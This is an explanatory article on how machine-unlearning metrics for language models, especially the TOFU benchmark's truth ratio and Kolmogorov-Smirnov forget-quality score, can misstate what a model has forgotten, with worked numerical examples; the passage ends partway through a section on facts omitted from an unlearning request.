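# Unlearning metrics that rely on references, and how they can misstate what a model has forgotten

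## What unlearning is and what a reference model is for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen part of its training data. It is urgent now mostly because of large language models (LLMs), which developers train on text from the web and which can then reproduce pieces of that text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions social security numbers and the text of the Harry Potter novels as examples of such text.

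Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data, but a company can delete a record from its database while still running a model that learned from it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the fine did not survive a court challenge, so it is not yet clear how strictly the law will be enforced. Copyright is another motive, and the same paper describes lawsuits by several newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their articles. Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as information about biological weapons. These safety requests often come without a list of documents to delete, and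 Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would not call the result unlearning.

### The retain-only model

Suppose a developer has to remove the influence of some training data from a model. That data is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The model before any unlearning is the original model. An unlearning method changes it into the unlearned model, usually by training it a little further. Training from scratch on the retain set alone would instead produce the retain-only model, which papers also call the retrained model, the retain model or the oracle.

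The retain-only model is the accepted standard because the forget set never touched it. It shows directly what the model would have been like without the data, including what it would have said when asked about them. (There are doubts about this standard, mostly about which retain-only model to use and when the comparison makes sense.)

Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same data give two different models. The formal definitions allow for this. Exact unlearning, in the version Yoon and colleagues adopt, requires that the unlearned model follow the same probability distribution as a model retrained on the retain set. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance. One common way to measure the distance takes two small numbers, ε and δ, and demands for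 every set S of possible outcomes that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retain-only model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome could be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Hardly anyone can check this for an LLM. The guidelines of the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, a contest for smaller models, called for training and forgetting on more than 500 copies of a model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) rule this out for language models because it would take too much compute. Even one retraining run is usually impractical. Earlier researchers tried to reduce the compute needed by splitting the training data into shards, so that a deletion affected only part of the system, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) judges even partial retraining too compute-intensive at billions of parameters.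 Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* that deletion requests also arrive one after another, which can make repeated retraining intractable.

A developer who had the resources to train the retain-only model would deploy it and have no need of unlearning. Researchers therefore train retain-only models for small test cases, score unlearning methods against them, and hope that the ranking holds where retraining is impractical.

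### Likelihood

Most scores for language models start from the probability that a model gives to a text. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens it contains. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that product.

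If the original model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the answer's likelihood is their product, 0.616, and its NLL, in natural logarithms, is 0.49. If an unlearning method lowers each probability to 0.1, the likelihood falls to 0.0001 and the NLL rises to 9.2. A high NLL means the model would rarely produce the text. Long texts have low likelihoods simply because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.89 before unlearning and 0.1 after.

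An NLL of 9.2 suggests forgetting, but the target value comes from the reference model, which is trained only on the retain data. If the reference model gave the same answer an NLL of 5, the method would have overshot, making the answer less likely than it is under a model never trained on it. If the reference model gave it an NLL of 15, some of the knowledge would probably remain.

### Two things called a reference

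The word "reference" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them causes much confusion. A reference *model* is a model used as the standard of comparison, here the retain-only model. A reference *output* is a fixed item used to check a model's behaviour, either a written answer or the label that a classifier (a separate model that sorts images into categories) gives a picture.

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) criticize the use of reference outputs. They call a metric "reference-specific" if it judges forgetting by chosen answers or by a classifier, and they propose a metric, FADE, that samples freely from the models instead. They do not object to the retain-only model, which FADE requires.

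| Score | Needs a retain-only model | Needs fixed answers or labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the correct answer | no | yes |
| Share of images that a classifier does not assign to the forgotten style | no | yes |
| Forget quality (Maini and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| FADE (Cho and colleagues) | yes | no |

The term "reference model" can also be confusing because Zhang and colleagues use it for the *original* model, as in preference training. In their paper, a small distance from the reference model means that little has changed, whereas in Cho and colleagues' paper it means that unlearning has worked.

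Leaving out the reference model changes what a benchmark measures, even if the questions stay the same. Yoon and colleagues point to later studies that use the TOFU data without a retain-only model and count failure to reproduce the stored answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would score very well on such a test.

### The TOFU data

Most of the dispute over forgetting scores for language models involves TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10%), and the remaining authors form the retain set.

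Maini and colleagues tried to make the invented authors' details hard to guess. In a trial with a plain prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could learn these patterns from ordinary web text without seeing the dataset. For the final version, they specified the birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in each prompt and drew title words from a list of real books.

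A clean retain-only model is possible because the 200 authors are invented. Nobody can list every document in an LLM's training data that mentions a real person, so a model retrained without the known documents might still learn the facts from others. Facts about an invented author come from a single source, which experimenters can leave out. They start with a model that has finished its general training (pretraining). To make the original model, they train it briefly on material about all 200 authors, which is called finetuning. To make the retain-only model, they do the same finetuning without the forget set, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

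Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's output, to check that the finetuning worked. Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before finetuning and 0.98 after it. The model scored above zero before it knew anything about the authors, probably in part because the questions contain the author's name and the answers are full sentences. If the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and a model puts "Romance" at the end instead, eight of the ten words match and the wrong answer scores 0.8. An unlearned model with a ROUGE near zero is therefore not behaving like a model that never learned about the authors.

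TOFU's retain-only model starts from the same pretrained model as the original instead of being trained from scratch, and the original learned the facts to be forgotten in five passes of finetuning. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that teaching a model facts in order to remove them ensures that the model has seen them but also changes what it knew before. The dataset has also been public since 2024, so newer base models may have seen it in pretraining, and a retain-only model built on one of them may not be free of the facts to be forgotten.

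### Five unlearning methods

Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU, and the same names recur throughout the literature.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by raising the NLL of the forget-set answers instead of lowering it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reported little or no harm to the general abilities of larger models. But NLL has no upper limit, and when Zhang and colleagues ran GA on TOFU, the model's usefulness soon dropped to zero.

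Gradient difference (GD) combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set, in order to hold the other abilities in place.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was developed to fit models to human judgements, and trains a model to favour one response to a prompt over another. In unlearning, the favoured response is a refusal such as "I do not know the answer" and the other is the true answer.

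Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO), which drops the favoured response and keeps only the push against the true answer. The push weakens as that answer becomes less likely. With the method's strength setting β at 1, an answer that has fallen to 1% of its original probability receives about 2% of the initial push.

The inverted hinge loss (IHL) of Cha and colleagues lowers the probability of each unwanted token and raises that of the most likely alternative. The loss is 1 + p(unwanted token) − p(most likely other token), which cannot go below zero, so training does not diverge as it can with GA.

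### What a good score may hide

A forgetting score can improve, or even look close to perfect, in the presence of three quite different faults.

A model may retain knowledge after unlearning. When Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent (GA) to the 1% forget set, forget quality improved greatly, though not to a passing value. The model still answered, word for word, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap between apparent and actual forgetting, which researchers found by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

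A model may earn a high forget quality because it is damaged. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can score well by giving right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, since a retain-only model doesn't favour the right answer either. They therefore also report model utility, which they compute on the retain set, real authors and world facts, but not on the forget set. This second score catches a model that has broken down altogether, but it can miss damage confined to the forgotten topic. That seems to have happened with IHL on the 10% forget set. Cho and colleagues found both scores near their best values, yet the model repeated the word "the" when they asked about the profession of one forgotten author's father.

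Finally, the model's behaviour may reveal that something was removed. Retain-only models answer the same question with a plausible job, such as dermatologist or videographer. The model unlearned with DPO tends towards replies like "My understanding doesn't cover that subject". A retain-only model gives such replies an NLL of 72, against 9.9 in the unlearned model. Image generators show the same problem. With two methods that almost never produced a recognisable Van Gogh, requests for his style resulted in pictures in no style at all, whereas models that had never seen the style produced a consistent but wrong one.

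*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell unlearned models from their originals by their responses, most reliably on prompts close to the forgotten topic. This is weak evidence that unlearning leaves a trace, because a retain-only model would also differ from the original on those prompts. A better test would compare the unlearned model with the retain-only one. How much such a trace matters depends on why the data had to be removed. A visible refusal does little harm if the aim was to withhold instructions for a weapon, but after a privacy request it can identify the person who made the request.

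## How TOFU's forget quality score is computed

Maini and colleagues calculate forget quality, a number between 0 and 1, from the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of written answers, so the model does not have to generate any text. Each question about a forgotten author yields one number, the truth ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retain-only model.

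### The truth ratio

For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the score uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", instead of the sentence that the original model learned ("... predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction"). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the paraphrase and then five false versions, which keep the paraphrase's wording but change the fact, such as one that ends in "Romance".

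For each of the six sentences they take the length-normalised probability, P(answer | question)^(1/number of tokens), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The truth ratio R is then

R = (average length-normalised probability of the five wrong answers) / (length-normalised probability of the paraphrased correct answer)

Suppose the original model gives the paraphrase 0.80 and the wrong answers 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50. The wrong answers average 0.45, so R is 0.45/0.80, or 0.56. A retain-only model should favour the right genre only slightly, if at all. If it gives the paraphrase 0.50 and the wrong answers the same average of 0.45, R is 0.90. The numbers in this example are invented, but the R values are close to reported ones. *Nullify* (2026) reports a peak near 0.56 to 0.58 for an original model and distributions centred on 0.90 and 0.91 for retain-only models.

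Length normalisation makes the difference between 0.56 and 0.90 look modest. If every answer is 12 tokens long, the right answer is about 1,000 times as likely as a typical wrong one at a ratio of 0.56, but only about 3.5 times as likely at 0.90.

Maini and colleagues score a paraphrase because finetuning may inflate the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on, compared with other ways of stating the same fact. They want to detect a model that no longer recites the sentence but still favours the correct fact. The drawback is that a model can also keep the trained sentence while the paraphrase becomes less likely. Cho and colleagues got far worse scores when they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases.

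TOFU uses a ratio because raw probabilities vary too much between models. Two retain-only models trained with different random seeds may give the same answer different probabilities, although neither has seen it. Dividing by the probability of the correct answer removes the effect of a model's general tendency to give high or low probabilities.

Papers do not all compute the truth ratio, R, in the same way. TOFU reports max(0, 1 − R) on data the model should keep, because a low ratio is good there. *GROM* (2026) describes an evaluation pipeline that averages min(R, 1/R) on the forget set, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 both count as 0.5. *GUARD* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities instead of the ordinary average. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and the other four have 0.1 each, the ordinary average is 0.26 and the geometric mean is 0.16.

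### From truth ratios to a p-value

The 10% forget set has 400 questions, so each model has 400 truth ratios. A model's empirical distribution function gives, for any value x, the share of its ratios that are at or below x. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest vertical gap, D, between the unlearned model's function and the retain-only model's. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.7, compared with 40% of the retain-only model's, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, D is 0.2. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

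Maini and colleagues considered the Wilcoxon test and the paired t-test but rejected them because they compare medians or means, and two distributions can have the same centre but different shapes. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) reports a difference in shape between one version of its unlearning method, which produced many truth ratios close to 1, and the retrained model, which had more extreme values. A second version produced more extreme values, matched the retrained model better and got a higher forget quality.

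However, the KS test ignores which question each ratio came from. Suppose a retain-only model happens to guess 40 of the 400 answers correctly and has low ratios on them. An unlearned model might guess none of these but still remember 40 others. The two collections of ratios could be identical, giving a D of 0, even though the unlearned model has kept 40 facts. Comparing the ratios question by question would show the difference.

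The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. In Maini and colleagues' appendix, the test rejects sameness at significance level α when

D > √(−ln(α/2)/2) × √((n + m)/(nm))

where n and m are the numbers of truth ratios. Both models answer the same questions, so m equals n and the second factor is √(2/n). The p-value is the smallest α at which the test rejects, and solving for it gives

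p ≈ 2·exp(−n·D²)

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives the same approximation. The approximation is inaccurate for very small gaps, where it can exceed 1, and for very large ones, so computing exact values requires a longer formula.

Forget quality is this p-value, and a model usually passes if the value is above 0.05. Because failing values can be tiny, many papers report the logarithm. In base 10, the pass mark of 0.05 becomes −1.3 and a p-value of 10⁻¹⁹ becomes −19. The base needs checking, because a paper's scores may not fit the base it states. Cho and colleagues describe their scores as base-10 logarithms, but they report −31.05 for the 1% set with the original answers. If the test used one ratio for each of the 40 questions, the lowest possible score would be −22.7, from a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³ when the two sets of ratios don't overlap. They may have used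 natural logarithms, or more data points than questions.

### Validation and first results

Maini and colleagues illustrate the score with three comparisons of truth ratios. They finetuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on the same 90% retain set, and comparing the two models' ratios on that set gave a p-value of 0.9003. Comparing a single retain-only Llama model's ratios on the retain set with its ratios on the forget set gave a p-value of 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹. Comparing the retain-only and original Llama models on the 10% forget set gave 2.428 × 10⁻¹⁹.

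The paper's appendix gives 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ for what looks like this last comparison and 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one with a random model, so a value may be mislabelled. The conclusion is the same either way, since both are far below 0.05. The appendix also compares models finetuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data with one another. On forget-set questions that neither model in a pair had seen, the p-values were high, as they should be, ranging from 0.77 to 0.99.

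Two other checks went less well. Maini and colleagues expected a retain-only model to be indistinguishable, on the forget set, from a pretrained model that had never seen any of the authors and from a model with random weights.

| Model compared with the retain-only model | 10% set | 5% set | 1% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Pretrained model without finetuning | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
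| Model with random weights | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

Maini and colleagues count the pretrained model's values as high, but two of the three are below 0.05. This model has nothing to forget, and it probably fails because it has not learned from the other authors what TOFU's answers are usually like. A low forget quality therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the forget set. According to *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), two-sample tests in general have this problem, because a sensitive test will reject even a model retrained from scratch without the forget data if its training settings differ from those of the reference. One remedy the paper suggests is to test whether the unlearned model is close to the retrained model relative to its distance from the original.

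The random model scored as badly as the original model. It presumably assigns almost equal probabilities to right and wrong answers on every question, so its ratios cluster near 1, while the retain-only model's ratios are spread out.

Maini and colleagues then scored four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, training on refusals, and KL minimisation, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's. On the 1% forget set, every p-value was below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and at or below 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. Increasing the passes through the forget set from five to ten did not bring Phi-1.5's p-values above 0.05. On the larger sets, some models scored well but had become unusable. After two passes of KL minimisation, Llama answered a question about one author's literary future with a sentence that ended in "running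 running running".

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later methods often pass. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.74 on the 10% set with AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers to the true ones.

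### The number of questions

The p-value depends on the gap and, very strongly, on the number of questions. The last column below gives the gap between the original and retain-only models, calculated from Maini and colleagues' p-values.

| Forget set | Questions | p-value if D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes | D of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
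| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Scores on different forget sets cannot be compared, because a gap of 0.2 that passes comfortably with 40 questions fails by a wide margin with 400. The original model's distribution is closer to the retain-only model's on the 10% set than on the 1% set, yet its p-value is over a thousand trillion times smaller on the 10% set.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude". Every method in that paper scored worse on the 5% set than on the 1% set. Mekala and colleagues note that earlier researchers found larger subsets much harder to forget. Some of that difficulty may come from the test, and larger sets may also be harder to unlearn, but p-values alone can't separate the two effects.

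High scores have the same problem. *Nullify* reports scores of 0.96 on the 5% set and 0.58 on the 10% set. Under the full KS formula, these correspond to gaps of about 0.050 and 0.055, so the method matched the retain-only model almost equally well on both sets despite the large drop in score. Papers could easily avoid this confusion by reporting D and the number of questions beside the p-value.

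### What a high p-value means

A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, and with few questions the test can miss a large one. Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like the retain-only model on 32 of the 40 questions in the 1% set but still knows the answers to the other eight, a fifth of the set. Those eight can shift the distribution by at most 8/40, so D is at most 0.2, the p-value is at least about 0.40, and the model passes.

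Papers often overinterpret the p-value. Maini and colleagues' appendix calls forget quality a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, and *Oblivionis* (2025) calls it confidence that they are different. Both are wrong, because the calculation assumes the distributions are the same and measures only how surprising the data would be in that case. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes any p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting and justifies that threshold by citing the dataset's 4,000 instances. But the test uses only the forget-set questions, and TOFU's standard splits have at most 400 of them.

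Ranking methods that have already passed is also risky. When a KS test compares two independent samples from the same distribution, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so 0.9 is no better than 0.5. TOFU's samples are not independent, because both models answer the same questions and their ratios tend to rise and fall together. This probably raises the scores of well-matched models, as in the comparisons between retain-only models, and it makes the nominal 5% error rate unreliable.

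Scores also vary a lot between runs. In Mekala and colleagues' experiments on the 10% set, a method that trains on refusals averaged 0.37 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26. AltPO scored 0.74 with five invented answers per question and 0.25 with ten. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because it was "highly sensitive" and often very low. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported result. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports each method at the epoch with the highest forget quality. Block and colleagues choose each method's settings by forget quality on two random seeds and then average over five trials, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

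### Gibberish and model utility

The truth ratio divides one probability by another, so it doesn't show whether both are low. Suppose a damaged model gives the correct paraphrase a length-normalised probability of 0.0010 and the wrong answers an average of 0.0009. Its truth ratio is 0.90, the same as that of the healthy retain-only model, which gives them 0.50 and 0.45. If the ratios match like this across the forget set, the damaged model passes.

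Maini and colleagues suggest that even a random model might pass, although theirs failed. To pass, a broken model has to match both the typical size and the spread of the retain-only model's ratios, and some do. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, only one older method passed on the 1% set with a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.58, but the model had collapsed and often produced gibberish.

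Model utility should expose such cases. On each of its three datasets, Maini and colleagues measure the length-normalised probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and max(0, 1 − R). For real authors and world facts, they divide the correct answer's probability by the total for all the answer choices. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result reduces it sharply. If eight results are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71 but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

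Checking model utility alongside forget quality is enough to reject a model when the damage is general. Block and colleagues tested RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set questions towards a random direction. On the 5% set with Llama 3.1 8B, RMU had an average forget quality of 0.532, well above the pass mark, but a model utility of 0.000. Gradient difference on the 10% set also passed, with a forget quality of 0.065 and a utility of 0.000.

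Small differences in model utility are harder to interpret. In the same experiments, the original model scored 0.637 and the UnDIAL method raised this to 0.697 on the 10% set, although ROUGE on the same three datasets fell slightly. Block and colleagues conclude that model utility is unreliable, because a model can score higher by giving correct answers higher probabilities without writing better answers. They prefer to use only the harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores. That choice also favours their own method, which deliberately lowers probabilities and has a model utility of 0.612, below several competitors.

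Neither version covers the forgotten authors, and Mekala and colleagues found a clear case of damage confined to them. On the 10% set, a Llama-2-7B model unlearned with negative preference optimisation had a forget quality of 0.68 and a model utility of 0.64, slightly above the original model's 0.62. When asked for the profession of one forgotten author's father, the unlearned model produced a string of word fragments ending in "the link' link's".

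To measure this, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer to a forget-set question was coherent and consistent with the question. Only 20% of the unlearned model's answers passed, while all of the retain-only model's did. They also ran a KS test comparing a gibberish detector's scores for the two models' answers, which gave a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. The judge accepts coherent refusals, so a model that refuses every question about the forgotten authors can still get a perfect score.

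## Changing the answers and questions used as references

Forget quality uses one paraphrase of each correct answer, so a simple check is to score a different correct answer and see whether the result holds. Cho and colleagues did this with the sentences the model had learned in training.

### Scoring the original answer

They finetuned LLaMA3.1-8B on all of TOFU and then applied gradient ascent (GA) to the 1% and the 10% forget sets. They computed each unlearned model's forget quality twice, first with TOFU's paraphrases in the denominator of the truth ratio and then with the original answers. On the 1% set, the model's log forget quality was −20.73 before unlearning. GA raised it to −5.03 with the paraphrases, but the same unlearned model scored −31.05 with the original answers. Using the original answers also lowered the score on the 10% set, so the problem isn't limited to small forget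 sets.

An invented example shows how the choice of answer can matter so much. The probabilities are length-normalised and belong to a single question.

| | Original answer | Paraphrase | Wrong answers (average) | Truth ratio with the paraphrase | Truth ratio with the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Unlearned model | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

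The unlearned model has hardly forgotten anything, but with the paraphrase it looks identical to the retain-only model, and it would pass if the other questions followed the same pattern. If the original answer is 12 tokens long, a length-normalised probability of 0.95 means that the unlearned model writes it word for word 54% of the time. The retain-only model would do so less than once in a billion attempts.

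Cho and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the NLL of every forget-set answer in both models. After GA on the 1% set, the paraphrases had similar NLLs in the two models, but the original answers all had NLLs near zero in the unlearned model.

The sentences GA trains against are the ones that survive, possibly because GA starts slowly on text the model gives high probability. Its push on a token is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token at 0.999 gets only 1/400 of the push that a token at 0.6 gets. Paraphrases contain less probable tokens, and small changes to the model's weights may shift those first.

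### The arithmetic of −31.05

A score of −31.05 is too low to be the base-10 logarithm of a p-value from 40 questions, because the lowest possible value is −22.7. There are about 1.08 × 10²³ ways to divide 80 truth ratios into two groups of 40, and only two of them completely separate the high ratios from the low ones, so the p-value can't fall below 2/(1.08 × 10²³). An average over several training runs can't be lower either, because each run has the same limit. A score of −31.05 would require at least 54 ratios per model.

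The contradiction disappears if the scores are natural logarithms. The table below gives the p-value each score implies under the two readings, with the approximate KS gap D at 40 questions in brackets.

| Model and answers scored | Reported score | If base 10 | If natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, paraphrases | −20.73 | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ (0.97) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ (0.70) |
| After GA, paraphrases | −5.03 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ (0.54) | 0.0065 (0.38) |
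| After GA, original answers | −31.05 | 8.9 × 10⁻³² (impossible) | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ (0.83) |

The natural-logarithm reading also gives a more believable value for the model before unlearning, 0.70 rather than 0.97. That is closer to the gap of 0.45 that Maini and colleagues' results imply for their own original model on the 1% set, although they used an older Llama. The logarithm was probably mislabelled, but this is a guess, because Cho and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy where they report the figure.

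Most of the finding still holds. The swap makes the score much worse whichever base Cho and colleagues used, and neither the NLL plot nor the model's verbatim repetition of forgotten answers involves p-values. The printed evidence for the repetition is thin, though. They show two examples, and only the one about the parents' jobs is usable, because in the other the question asks for an author's name and the answer lists two of his books.

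Even with the paraphrases, the unlearned model fails the test under either reading. A reader who sees the score rise from −20.73 to −5.03 might mistake the improvement for partial success.

### Facts that survive in other words

A model can also stop producing the trained sentence while retaining the fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this "spurious unlearning". They applied GA and negative preference optimisation (NPO) to Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's 10% forget set and generated each model's most likely answers. They scored the models on the probability of the original answer, its ROUGE-L overlap with the model's answer, and max(0, 1 − R), where R is the truth ratio. Lower scores on all three are supposed to mean that the model has forgotten more.

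The GA model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always", and it scored 0.00 on all three. The NPO model fluently answered a question about which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The trained answer was "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and the model wrote "She mainly writes in English". The probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, because the new sentence keeps the fact but little of the original wording.

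This example is weaker than it looks, since a model that had never heard of the author might also guess English. The third score is less misleading than the other two. It fell from 0.63 to 0.34, which means the truth ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.66. Retain-only models in other experiments had ratios centred near 0.9, so comparing the ratio with that of a retain-only model would probably have shown that some knowledge remained. Without that comparison, GA's 0.00 looks like the best possible result.

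Li and colleagues explain the NPO result by what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so when training makes one answer less likely, the others must become more likely in total. Most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely, which are often rephrasings of the trained sentence. Suppose a model gives the trained sentence a probability of 0.90, rephrasings of it 0.06 and everything else 0.04. If unlearning cuts the trained sentence to 0.10 and the rest grow in proportion, the rephrasings rise to 0.54. The trained sentence loses almost nine-tenths of its probability, but the chance that the model states the fact falls only from 0.96 to 0.64.

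To test the idea, they sampled answers from the original model and sorted them into bands by likelihood. The most likely fifth gained probability early in unlearning under both methods. The gain lasted with NPO but later disappeared with GA as the model broke down. They also had a language model judge how close different models' answers were in meaning to the original ones. NPO's answers were much closer than a retrained model's, and nearly as close as the original model's most likely alternatives. The retrained model can guess "English" just as easily, so this comparison is much better evidence than the single example.

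Their main results suggest that combining several scores doesn't solve the problem. One composite combines two measures of verbatim memorisation with the probability of a paraphrased answer and the truth ratio. On the 10% set, NPO with added training on the retain set had composites of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57 on three sizes of Llama. The retrained models had 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57. By that measure NPO had matched retraining almost exactly, although the judge had found its answers too close to the originals. (The judged NPO model may not have had the same settings, so the two results are not a perfect contrast.)

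Li and colleagues propose unlearning the model's own most likely answers along with the trained ones. In their experiments, this lowered the probability of the rephrasings as well as the target, and the judge rated the results higher than those of the older methods.

### Sentences outside the forget set

Rephrased answers still respond to the benchmark's own questions. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether forgetting extends to text that is not in the forget set but that a model could have learned from it. They focus on requests based on copyright or safety, where the requester usually wants more removed than a list of exact sentences.

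In their first experiment, they finetuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then unlearned one novel with NPO. They scored the fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, which uses the least likely tokens in a sentence to estimate whether the model was trained on it. Sentences tended to look less forgotten the further their internal representations in the model were from those of the novel. But the model was trained directly on the fan fiction and no one had tried to remove it, so a retain-only model would have learned it too.

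For the main experiment, they generated new sentences. They first trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set to find out which other text becomes more likely when a model learns this material. They then had the model continue each forget-set sentence and repeatedly rephrase the result, favouring words to which the copy gave high probability while pushing the sentence away from the forget set in the model's representation space. They kept a sentence only if it was fluent, was far enough from the forget set, and its likelihood rose more with the extra training than that of the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences. Each surrogate set had 100 sentences.

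They applied seven metrics to 18 unlearned models, made from three language models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU). The metrics were

- the likelihood of a sentence
- that likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses (the zlib ratio)
- Min-K% Prob and a later variant
- how much of the sentence an optimised prompt could recover
- the likelihood after partly reversing the unlearning
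- the likelihood according to an earlier layer of the model.

For each model and metric, Jia and colleagues took the difference between the mean scores on the surrogate and the forget set and divided it by the pooled standard deviation. They counted a result as inconsistent if its absolute value exceeded 0.5. Of the 126 results, 61.1% were inconsistent, and these were very unevenly spread.

| Forget set | Inconsistent results | Of these, surrogate looks more forgotten |
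|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 2 |
| Biological-weapons text | 22 of 42 | 7 |

In 68 of the 77 inconsistent results, the surrogate looked less forgotten, which would make a score on the forget set too optimistic. Eight of the nine exceptions came from the zlib ratio. The novel accounts for half of the inconsistent results. At least the Llama model in that group had also trained on the fan fiction, and that training may have preserved some of the novel's content in the model.

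A larger problem is that the study has no retain-only model. Jia and colleagues left out metrics that need one because retraining is too expensive. But models tend to assign high probability to their own writing, and the surrogate sentences are fluent text that a model wrote. A retain-only model might therefore also assign them higher probability than the forget set, in which case part of the gap would not reflect leftover knowledge. Checks on word use confirmed that the surrogate sentences were about the right subject, but not that a model could have learned them only from the forget set.

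Jia and colleagues also consider whether the problem is in the unlearning methods rather than the metrics, since a method may remove exact sentences and leave related ones intact. They reply that a metric for copyright or safety requests should then report the worst result across both kinds of text. That seems right for those requests, but the result would depend on which related text someone chooses to include.

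### Facts missing from the request

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, because they controlled which facts the model had learned. They used 15 questions about each of 20 TOFU authors. The model learned the answers to ten questions per author, and the unlearning request covered only five of those ten. They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent and measured the probability of the correct answers.

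| Facts | Before | After 12 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.312 |
| Omitted, same authors | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.624 |
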